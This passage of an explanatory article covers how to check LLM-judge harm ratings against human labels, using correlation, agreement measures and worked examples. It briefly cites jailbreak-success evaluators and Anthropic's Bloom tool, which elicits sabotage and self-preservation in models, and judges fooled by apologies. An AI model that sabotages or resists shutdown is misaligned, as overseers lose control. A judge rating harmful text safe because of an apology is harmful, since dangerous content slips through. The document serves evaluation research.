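# Measuring agreement between model-generated numeric risk ratings and human labels

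## Numeric risk ratings and the human labels they are checked against

A numeric risk rating is a number that a language model gives to a text, an action or a response to measure how harmful or unsafe it is. Developers use these ratings to filter training data, moderate user posts, and count how often attacks on a chatbot succeed. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and before relying on it they usually test it on a sample of items that people have also scored. Each item then has a model rating from the judge and a human label from one person or a group. How well the two match depends on the judge, on how the researchers turned its output into a number, and on what they asked people. Studies differ considerably on the last two.

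### How a model produces a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a rating and use the number it writes. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge reads a harmful instruction and an assistant's response, then returns an integer from 1 to 5. The prompt describes the levels in words. For example, a response that declines the request gets a 1, and one that offers only a warning or general information of no practical use gets a 2. Other studies ask for a score from 0 to 100, which can look more precise than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, to score 2,100 responses for alignment on such a scale, with low scores for answers that endorse harm. The judge used only ten of the 101 possible values, all multiples of five, and gave more than four fifths of the responses either a 20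 or a 30.

A model's written rating also depends partly on chance. Language models normally draw each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same judge can rate the same item 30 on one run and 40 on the next. Averaging over repeated runs removes most of this noise. If single ratings scatter by about 10 points, the mean of 25 independent ratings scatters by about 2. Ratings can also be averaged over models. The Python package in *UQLM* (2025), which scores answers for correctness, sends each item to several judges and returns the average, median and minimum of their scores.

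Where a provider exposes the token probabilities, there is a cheaper route. Instead of drawing from the distribution many times, researchers compute its mean directly:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i i \cdot p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the judge writes the score $i$. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives a rating of 34. Taking the most probable score would give 30 and discard the other probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that this can erase the whole difference between two responses. Suppose that on a 1 to 5 scale the judge puts 51% on 3 and 49% on 4 for one response, and 51% on 3 and 49% on 1 for another. The most probable score is 3 for both, but the weighted means are 3.49 and 2.02.

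The evidence mostly favours the weighted mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually beat the single decoded score, although no score range worked best for every judge and dataset. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a study of corporate climate disclosures, weighting by probability separated the "A-List" companies from the others more clearly.

The formula assumes that every score is a single token, and it can go badly wrong when one isn't. Nadaf's judge wrote 85 as an 8 followed by a 5, so reading only the first token would give 8. Nadaf points out that this would have pushed every coherence score into single digits without raising an error. Some probability may also fall on tokens that are not numbers. If 10% does, and the rest is not rescaled to sum to one, the 34 above becomes 30.6. If the model reasons in writing before it scores, the probabilities at the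 final number reflect only that one line of reasoning, whereas repeated runs sample several. Finally, the weighted mean is 50 whether the judge puts all the probability on 50 or half on 0 and half on 100.

Rubrics calculate a rating from several component scores. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six tools for deciding whether a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, has worked. Two of them return a score between 0 and 1. StrongReject gives refusals a zero, then rates the remaining responses for how convincing and how specific they are and combines the two ratings. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each on five levels, and adds up the weighted scores. The final rating depends on the weights as much as on the judge. For example, the grader in *Taming Variability* (2025), which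 marks short factual answers from 0 to 100, gives correctness a weight of 0.60 and clarity 0.05. Under its weights, an answer with full marks for correctness and none for anything else would score 60, although no such case was observed.

The last kind of rating is a probability of harm. The judge can write it out: one prompt in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) asks for a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a text is toxic. Or the researchers can ask a yes/no question and read the probability off the tokens, as in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns the correctness of reasoning but uses a method that carries over:

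$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model assigns 54% probability to "yes", 36% to "no" and 10% to other words, $p$ is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The two methods can give different numbers, because in one the model writes out a probability as text, and in the other $p$ is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

### What people supply

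Suppose five people rate one comment for harm from 0 to 100 and give it 10, 10, 20, 30 and 90. The mean is 32, the median (the middle score) is 20 and the maximum is 90. If a score of 50 or more counts as a flag, the share of raters who flag the comment is 0.2 and the majority verdict is "not harmful". Any of these can serve as the human label. A model rating of 32 would match the mean but be 12 points too high against the median.

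The method of combining several raters' labels can change how a dataset's labels are distributed. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each comment on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". When each comment was scored by its median rating, 53% of the comments fell into the lowest category and 1% into the highest. When each was scored by its maximum rating, the comments were spread fairly evenly over the scale, often because one of the five raters had given a high rating.

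Jailbreak research often uses majority votes to decide human labels. JailbreakQR, one of the two datasets that Mu used, contains 400 prompt-response pairs. Three annotators each labeled every pair as failed, partially successful or successful, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Mu then counted partial success as success because most of the six tools give only a yes or a no.

The usual label for toxicity is the share of annotators who called a text toxic. *Civil Comments*, a set of about two million comments from news sites, labels each comment this way. It was released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds moderation tools. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the label as an average over up to ten raters. Both descriptions can be correct, since the average of yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0 is the share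 of yeses.

A label may also be calculated from raters' judgments instead of assigned by them directly. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) turned yes/no categories into a severity score by giving each category a weight (12 for severe toxicity, 8 for a threat, 6 for an insult, 4 for plain toxicity) and adding up the weights. A comment that raters marked as both toxic and a threat therefore scores 12, the same as one they marked only as severely toxic. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so a model whose ratings don't match these scores has not necessarily misjudged the comments.

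### Severity, probability and the share who object

Before calculating agreement, researchers need to establish what people were rating. Severity of harm is how bad the outcome would be if it happened, and probability of harm is how likely it is to happen. The share of people who object describes the audience's reaction. Everyone may object to a mild insult that does little damage. A question about a rare poison concerns something lethal, but the person asking will almost certainly hurt nobody, and a panel may be evenly divided over whether to object.

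Some studies rate the likelihood and severity of harm separately. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses one scale from 1 to 7 for how likely a response is to harm a particular user and another for how severe the harm would be. A response can get a 7 on one and a 2 on the other, and raters with only a single "risk" scale would each have to combine the two in their own way.

More often, papers confuse these quantities. Since 2017 Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity between 0 and 1 and will run until December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. In *SGM* (2025), a score from the same service indicates how severe the toxicity is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241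 papers that use or study the service in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), and they accept neither reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so on their account a score expresses the classifier's confidence under an even split that no real collection of comments resembles. If a comment scores 0.7 and people rate its severity at 40 out of 100, the 30-point gap is not evidence that either the score or the rating is wrong.

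For the benchmark *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They then tested several systems, including WildGuard, a 2024 classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's probability differed from the human ratings by 0.364 on average, and its safe-or-unsafe verdict, scored as 0 or 1, differed by 0.403. Random guessing was off by 0.386, and GPT-4.1, which they asked directly for a harm score, was off by 0.263. WildGuard may simply be a weak classifier. But a verdict of 0 or 1 has to be off by about half the scale on a borderline prompt, and Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to come from the three middle levels of harm.

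### Scales, and what a comparison can ask

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. The annotators for *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) graded responses from 1 to 5, where 2 means minor, negligible impact, 4 means significant harm with long-lasting consequences, and 5 means severe harm that may be irreversible. These definitions don't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Renumbering the levels as 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 would lose no information. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the reward scores developers use to train chatbots on human preferences rank responses without measuring the distance between them.

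On an interval scale, equal differences between scores represent equal differences in the quantity measured, which makes a mean meaningful. Harm scores from 0 to 100 are usually treated as interval data. Li and colleagues gave their raters a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example for 100, and told them to interpolate according to their own values. These examples define the ends of the scale, but it is still an assumption that a rater's 40 is halfway between 30 and 50 in harm. The mean of several people's scores depends on this assumption of equal spacing, as does the probability-weighted mean of a judge's 1 to 5 rating.

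A probability scale is stricter still, because its ratings should match how often the event occurs. Among items rated 0.7, the event should occur for 70%. Adding 0.1 to every rating preserves the order and the distances between ratings, but it makes correct probabilities wrong.

The scales used for ratings and labels limit which kinds of agreement can be measured. Ordinal data are enough to check whether ratings and labels put the items in the same order. Checking whether they are the same number requires a common scale, with the same end points and the same direction (100 is the safest score for Nadaf's judge and the most harmful one in PluriHarms). A rating can also be checked as an expectation, meaning that items rated 40 should have labels that average 40, even if single labels are well above or below that. A moderator who only wants to know which posts to remove may just check whether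 the rating and label lead to the same decision. Ratings can easily agree with labels in one of these ways but not another. For example, a judge that gave every item the average label would be right as an expectation but useless for ordering the items.

### Five items and two models

In a small example, two models rate five items, A to E, which have human labels from 10 to 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The shifted model rates every item 10 points below its human label. The compressed model keeps its ratings close to the middle of the scale.

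| Item | Human label | Shifted model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Mean | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 28.28 | 28.28 | 7.07 |

Both models put the items in the right order, but the shifted model's ratings never match the human labels. The compressed model's ratings match only for C and are off by 30 points for A and E. For example, it rates A 40, while the label is 10. If a platform removed everything rated 70 or above, it would remove D and E using the human labels, only E using the shifted model's ratings, and nothing using the compressed model's ratings.

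The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, $n$. It shows that the shifted model is low overall, and it gives no hint that anything is wrong with the compressed one. The standard deviation measures spread: subtract the mean from each value, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. For the human labels the differences are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, the squares average 800, and the root of 800 is 28.28. For the compressed model the squares average 50 and the root is 7.07, a quarter of the human spread. (Many software packages divide by $n - 1$ instead of $n$, which gives 31.62 and 7.91; the ratio stays the same.)

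A regression line is the straight line that predicts one set of numbers from another with the smallest sum of squared errors. To predict labels $y$ from ratings $x$, with means $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{x}$, the line is $y = a + bx$, where

$$b = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\bar{x}.$$

For the compressed model, the numerator is 1,000 and the denominator is 250, so the slope $b$ is 4 and the intercept $a$ is 50 − 4 × 50 = −150. The predicted label rises by four points for each extra point of rating, and a rating of 45 predicts a label of 30. For the shifted model, the line is $y = 10 + x$.

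The slope depends on whether researchers predict ratings from labels or labels from ratings, so a reader needs to know the direction to interpret a slope reported in a paper. Predicting the compressed model's ratings from the labels gives a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of 37.5. In this example, all five points lie exactly on one line, so predicting labels from ratings gives the same line written another way. Real ratings scatter, so the two directions give different lines.

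## What a correlation certifies and what it leaves open

Researchers who test a judge against human labels usually report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists correlation with human ratings among the usual evidence that a judge is valid. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 medical studies that report a correlation, with values from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. Yet the shifted model and the compressed model both get a perfect 1 on all the common coefficients, despite their errors.

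### Three coefficients

Pearson's $r$ uses the same numerator as the regression slope, but divides it by the spread of both sets of scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For the compressed model, the numerator is 1,000 and the denominator is the square root of 250 × 4,000, which is also 1,000. For the shifted model, both are 4,000.

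Replacing every rating $x$ with $c + dx$, where $d$ is positive, does not change the correlation. The mean becomes $c + d\bar{x}$, so each rating's distance from the mean becomes $d(x - \bar{x})$, and $c$ drops out. The numerator and denominator are both multiplied by $d$, so $d$ cancels too. The shifted model's ratings are $-10 + y$ and the compressed model's are $37.5 + 0.25y$, where $y$ is the label. Both therefore have the same correlation with the labels as the labels have with themselves, which is 1.

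Pearson's $r$ does change if the ratings are rescaled nonlinearly. A judge that rated items A to E as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 would order them correctly, but its $r$ would be only 0.72.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks. The lowest rating becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and tied items share the average of their ranks. Any change that preserves the order and ties of the ratings leaves the ranks unchanged. The judge with ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 therefore has a rho of 1, as do the shifted and compressed models.

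Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if the item with the higher rating also has the higher label, and discordant if it has the lower one. The version called tau-b allows for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_x)(N - T_y)}}$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs with equal ratings and with equal labels. Five items make ten pairs. For both models, all ten are concordant and none are tied, so tau-b is 10/10 = 1. The formula uses only the direction of each difference, so tau-b, like rho, stays the same under any order-preserving change.

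A coefficient that ignores how harshly or timidly a rater uses the scale is useful when only the order of the ratings matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with those of trained observers. They chose Kendall's tau because people and models both use rating scales in idiosyncratic ways, and they wanted to know only whether the two agreed on which lessons rated higher.

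### From a high correlation to a replacement

Most people who validate a judge want to stop collecting human labels. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of how well the parts of 70 survey summaries fitted together, on a scale from 1 to 3. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, with a rho of 0.62. The paper presents such judges as a "scalable alternative" to human evaluation, but adds that people may be better at catching subtle, context-specific points. For the translation benchmark *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compared the mean score from three small models with the mean score from three professional annotators on 300 translations. Pearson's $r$ was 0.78 and rho was 0.79. The three models now score translations by more than 50 other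 models.

Written out in full, the argument for replacing people goes like this:

1. On a sample of items, the judge's ratings correlate highly with the human labels.
2. New items will be like the sample, so the correlation will hold for them too.
3. Ratings that correlate highly with the labels are close to the labels.
4. So whatever people did with the labels, they can now do with the ratings.

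The claim about closeness is false, as the compressed model shows. Whether new items are like the sample has to be checked with data, and several of the cases below depend on it. But a weaker conclusion still holds.

A high correlation supports using ratings to rank items. If people can read only the 100 most harmful of 10,000 responses, the compressed model's ratings will select the same 100 as the labels. A high Pearson correlation also means that some straight line predicts the labels well. The best line leaves a share $1 - r^2$ of the variance in the labels unexplained. At $r = 0.8$ that share is 36%, so the typical error is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ times the standard deviation of the labels, or about 17 points for the labels in the example, whose standard deviation is 28.28.

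That is the error after the correction, which researchers still have to estimate from some labeled items. The shifted and compressed models need very different correction lines, and researchers can't tell from an $r$ of 1 which one applies. The line also holds only as long as the judge keeps using the scale in the same way.

Since $r$ is the same for every $c$ and every positive $d$, nothing that depends on $c$ or $d$ follows from it. This covers a lot of what people do with risk ratings. A rating of 60 goes with a label of 70 from the shifted model and a label of 90 from the compressed one. The correlation doesn't show how harmful the average response is, how widely harm varies, or how many responses exceed a cut-off of 70. It can't settle whether one judge is stricter than another either. (The concordance correlation coefficient and some versions of the intraclass correlation do penalize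 such differences.)

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model and 16 experts scored responses from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. On the dimension named "agreement", their scores correlated fairly well (rho = 0.70), but the model's average was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59. Using the model's average in place of the experts' would therefore give a result more than a point too low on a scale that spans only four points.

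A difference in level can also distort comparisons between the systems a judge scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge correlated with the consensus of three human raters about as well as the raters correlated with each other. But its scores were higher than theirs by 0.33 points for work people produced with GPT models, and by 0.15 points for work produced with Claude models. The 0.18-point advantage for GPT could be chance ($p$ = 0.07). If it is real, it would favour GPT models in any comparison of average scores, and the correlation would not show it.

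### The same judge on sixteen scales

Editing the prompt can change how a judge uses the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to score the same texts on 16 scales. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either decimals or only whole numbers, and was either centered on zero (such as −5 to +5) or free of negative numbers (such as 0 to 10). The models rated 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment, and 5,000 comments from *Civil Comments* for toxicity.

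Jo and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect. One such difference moved a score by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of the texts to a different third of the scale. Toxicity was by far the most sensitive task, with between 29% and 40% of comments moving to a different third, depending on which feature of the scale differed. Giving the models a detailed rubric had almost no effect, and letting the open models reason for longer reduced the shifts only slightly.

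Negative numbers caused the largest shifts in the toxicity scores. On scales with decimals that were centered on zero, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the upper third, compared with 12% to 22% without negative numbers. This is probably because the models treat zero as "not toxic" even when the prompt gives −5 as the lowest score. A judge that always did this would use only the upper half of the scale. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a comment it would otherwise rate 0.4 would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Because this change is linear, all three coefficients would stay the same, but a platform that removed everything in the upper third would remove the comment.

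Jo and colleagues also measured correlation with human labels, using Spearman's rho because converting scores to a common range doesn't affect it. Across all models, prompts and scales, rho for toxicity ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. The share of comments scored in the upper third of the range varied from 8% to 52%, compared with 43% for the human labels. Someone who picked a scale for its rho would have had little idea how many comments the judge would rate as highly toxic.

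The low correlations may be partly due to a mismatch between what the labels measure and what the models rated. The *Civil Comments* labels are the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, while the models rated how toxic it was. For film reviews, where the labels are average ratings of the same quality the models rated, rho was between 0.87 and 0.95.

### The range and mix of items

A correlation also depends on which items researchers include. Suppose there are two items at each value of the human label, and a judge rates one 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. The table shows the coefficients for four sets of items.

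| Items | Human labels (two items each) | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Narrow range | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Obvious cases | 10, 20, 80, 90 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| The safe half of the obvious cases | 10, 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The judge makes errors of the same size in every row. With errors like these, which are unrelated to the label and have a standard deviation of 10, Pearson's $r$ is

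$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 10^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the labels. It is 28.28 for the wide range and 7.07 for the narrow one, which gives 0.94 and 0.58. The narrow set isn't harder for the judge in any other sense. Its items just lie so close together that a 10-point error often reverses their order.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it can make a correlation overstate or understate how reliable a judge will be in use. A company might validate a judge on all of its traffic and then use it only on the borderline posts that a cheaper filter couldn't decide. The judge would order those posts much less reliably than its correlation on all traffic implied. Conversely, a benchmark like PluriHarms, which deliberately favours prompts of middling harm, will tend to give lower correlations than a random sample from a chatbot's logs.

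In the study of managerial decisions, the judge and the experts both gave scores near the ceiling on one dimension, which left little variance for a rank comparison. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) has a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o marked several models' answers to questions from Japan's national school tests and its marks were correlated with those of two human markers. For the Japanese language test, the correlation was about zero, and it fell to −0.598 without the open-weight models. There were only four open-ended questions, the human markers put accuracy near 25%, and GPT-4o sometimes gave a model 0%. This is too little evidence to conclude that GPT-4o gives higher marks to worse Japanese answers, but it is no reason to trust the marks either.

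The coefficients in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* don't rank the 13 judges by quality, because a judge with $r$ = 0.9 on a varied set of cases may make larger errors than one with $r$ = 0.6 on a set of similar cases.

The obvious cases in the table show how a mixture of item types can inflate a correlation. The judge gets 0.96 for the mixture, higher than for the evenly spread items in the first row, but only 0.45 within either the safe or the harmful half. Almost all of the correlation comes from the distance between the two groups. A cruder judge that gave 15 to every safe item and 85 to every harmful one could do even better, with a Pearson's $r$ of 0.99, a rho of 0.89 and a tau-b of 0.82, although it could not rank one safe item against another. Many safety test sets combine ordinary questions with blatant requests for help with crime. Researchers can guard against this inflation by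 calculating the coefficient separately for each type of item, or only for items that people found hard to place.

### Ties from coarse scores

Suppose a third judge rates items A to E as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 3. It never rates a less harmful item above a more harmful one, but $r$ and rho are both 0.95 and tau-b is 0.89, because the judge ties two of the ten pairs that the human labels separate.

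If the people had used the same three levels, their labels would also be 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and all three coefficients would rise to 1. The judge would be no better than before, but the labels would no longer record whether B is more harmful than A. A perfect coefficient on a coarse scale therefore shows agreement on fewer distinctions than one on a fine scale.

This affects real judges too. In the film review task, Jo and colleagues found the lowest correlations, 0.87 to 0.90, on scales with only three whole numbers. A 101-point scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge uses only a few of the points. Nadaf's judge gave either 20 or 30 to more than four fifths of the responses, so it must have tied at least 32% of all pairs. Averaging repeated runs or taking the probability-weighted mean would break many of these ties and change the correlation without changing the model. Two papers can therefore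 report different coefficients for the same judge only because they extract its ratings differently.

### Single responses and whole systems

Some studies correlate the ratings of individual responses. Others average the ratings for each system under test and then correlate the averages, which usually gives a much higher correlation.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations both across single responses and across model averages. People and a panel of judges rated 300 responses from 25 models for traits such as deference and guardedness. Across single responses, Pearson's $r$ ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Across the averages for the 25 models, the correlation for guardedness was 0.78. According to the paper, these 300 responses overstate how well the judges agree with people, because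 the researchers chose them to cover the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' own scores, which widened the range. When they averaged the judges' scores over all 2,500 responses, the correlation for guardedness was 0.63.

Averages correlate better because random errors cancel. Suppose the labels of single responses and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 20. Then $r$ is 20/√(20² + 20²) = 0.71. Averaging 100 responses from each system shrinks the errors to a standard deviation of 2. If the systems' average labels have a standard deviation of 5, $r$ is 5/√(5² + 2²) = 0.93. This higher figure is a fair basis for ranking systems but a poor one for deciding whether to block a particular response, because the judge's errors on single responses still have a standard deviation of 20.

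Averaging only reduces errors that vary randomly between responses. If a judge consistently favours the style of one developer's models, its ratings of those models all contain the same error, and averaging 100 or 10,000 of them won't remove it.

### A judge that follows the apology

A judge can also get a high correlation for the wrong reason. Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so in most collections of responses an apology is a good sign of safety. Suppose 50 safe responses have a label of 10 and 40 of them contain the words "I'm sorry", while 50 harmful responses have a label of 90 and none contain those words. A judge that rates a response 10 if it contains "I'm sorry" and 90 otherwise would have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the labels. It would also give a 10 to a response that said "I'm sorry" and then explained how to build a bomb.

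In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether 11 models from 2024 or earlier make this mistake when used as judges. The test set had 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about topics such as self-harm, misinformation and child sexual abuse. The judges chose the safer response in each pair or declared a tie, rather than giving numeric ratings. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology. An apology doesn't make harmful text safer, so the right answer was always a tie.

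GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time, with that version's wins exceeding its losses by 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 3 70B. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was nearly neutral, at −2. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare responses from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's responses. The effect was smaller, but the apology still changed that model's win rate by more than 2 percentage points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 for GPT-4 Turbo. Swapping the order of the two responses had an even larger effect, with shifts of up to 29 points.

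A judge's agreement with people did not predict whether apologies would sway its verdicts. The judges matched the majority human verdict in 62% to 71% of cases. Llama 3 70B was at the top of that range despite its strong preference for apologies, and Command R Plus, the judge least affected by them, was at the bottom. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts.

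These models are old, and current ones may well be harder to fool, but the reasoning applies to any model. If the safer responses in a test set also tend to contain apologies, a correlation can't show whether the judge recognizes harm or apologies. Researchers have to separate the two themselves, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did by adding apologies to responses without changing their safety.

Human labels can similarly fail to measure what people care about. Hardy and Kim also compared their models' lesson ratings with how much the teachers' students learned over the year. The models whose ratings were closest to the expert observers' matched the learning gains no better than the other models did, and in many cases matched them worse. A correlation with human labels shows that a model's risk ratings track the labels, but it takes separate evidence to show that the labels track the harm.

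### How Anthropic validated the Bloom judge

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates conversations to test how often a model shows a certain behavior, such as sabotage or self-preservation. A judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior is present. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They ask how "well-calibrated" the judge is and answer with Spearman's rho, which was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also published values of 0.747 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.468 for GPT-5, 0.273 for o4-mini and 0.234 for GPT-OSS-120B.

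In statistics, a judge is calibrated if the transcripts it scores 7 have human labels that average 7, and rho doesn't measure this. If Opus 4.1 scored every transcript two points lower than people did, rho would be the same, but the transcripts people scored 7 or 8 would drop below the cut-off and the elicitation rate would fall. Gupta and colleagues seem aware of this, because they also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human scores agreed most often in the low and high groups, and Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where one was low and the other high. This check is more relevant than the 0.86 correlation for a tool that depends on a cut-off at 7.

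With only 40 transcripts, a rho of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.92 by the usual approximation. The transcripts cover 12 behaviors, and three or four per behavior are too few to show whether a 7 for sabotage means the same as a 7 for self-preservation. Because the correlation pools all 12 behaviors, some of it could come from differences between behaviors rather than from the ordering of transcripts within each one.

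While developing the tool, Gupta and colleagues revised the judge's instructions in response to mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those two models in the comparison between judges. Some of GPT-5's deficit may also be noise, since its scores for the same transcript varied much more from run to run than the Claude models' scores did.

Bloom's rankings seem more stable than its rates. Anthropic tested how far four Claude models favour themselves when they have to choose between options. It found that the measured rates changed with the number of examples, the length of the conversation and the amount of reasoning, but Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias of the four under every setting.

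## Measures of agreement on the rating's own scale

Bloom's elicitation rate is right only if a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a person. Measures of absolute agreement can establish this, unlike a correlation, because they compare the numeric values of each rating and its label. Some of these measures give the error in points. Others compare the error with the variation among the items and return a coefficient with a maximum of 1.

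### Errors in points

Three measures start from the difference between the rating $x_i$ and the label $y_i$ of each item:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i), \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

The shifted model is 10 points low on every item, so its bias is −10 and its mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both 10. The compressed model's differences for items A to E are 30, 15, 0, −15 and −30. These cancel, so its bias is 0, but its MAE is 90/5 = 18 and its RMSE is √450 ≈ 21.2.

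Bias detects a shift but can miss compression entirely. It misses compression here only because the labels are balanced around 50. The compressed model's bias is −22.5 on items D and E alone, and +22.5 on A and B alone. Few safety datasets are balanced like this. The compressed model would appear to overrate harm on ordinary chatbot traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, and to underrate it on a collection of successful jailbreaks.

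MAE penalizes both faults. It is measured in rating points, so a platform can compare it with the distance between a typical post's rating and the platform's cut-off. It also needs a baseline for comparison. Rating all five items 50 would give an MAE of 24, so the compressed model's 18 is only a modest improvement on giving every item the same rating.

RMSE also penalizes both faults but gives more weight to large errors. If one judge is off by 10 points on each of 100 responses, and another is exactly right on 90 and off by 100 points on the other ten, both have an MAE of 10, but their RMSEs are 10 and 31.6. If those ten responses are bomb recipes rated as harmless, RMSE is the better summary. Neither measure shows whether the errors come from a shift, compression or random scatter. Separating these requires decomposing the squared error, a method for studying calibration.

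A Bland-Altman plot shows the pattern of differences between ratings and labels. Bland and Altman, two medical statisticians, popularized it in the 1980s for comparing clinical instruments. Each point is an item, with the average of its rating and label on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the bias, and two more lines mark the limits of agreement, 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below it. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

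For the shifted model, all five points lie on a flat line at −10, and the limits coincide with it. For the compressed model, the points fall on a straight line from +30 on the left to −30 on the right. The limits are about −46 and +46, wider than any difference in the data. The plot shows that the compressed model isn't noisy, though someone who saw only the bias and the limits in a table would conclude that it was right on average and very noisy. The downward slope means that the ratings have a narrower spread than the labels. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the judge could have known.

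Widening or narrowing the range of items changes these measures only if the judge's errors are larger on some items than on others.

### Lin's concordance correlation coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) in 1989. It has the same aim as a correlation but counts differences in level and spread as errors:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x, y)}{\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(y) + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

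The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance is the average product of the two scores' differences from their means. The labels have a variance of 800. The shifted model has the same variance, a covariance of 800 with the labels and a mean 10 points lower. Its CCC is therefore 1,600 / (800 + 800 + 100) = 0.94. The compressed model has the same mean as the labels, a variance of 50 and a covariance of 200 with the labels, so its CCC is 400 / (50 + 800 + 0) = 0.47.

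The CCC is also Pearson's $r$ multiplied by a factor, $C_b$, that depends only on level and spread:

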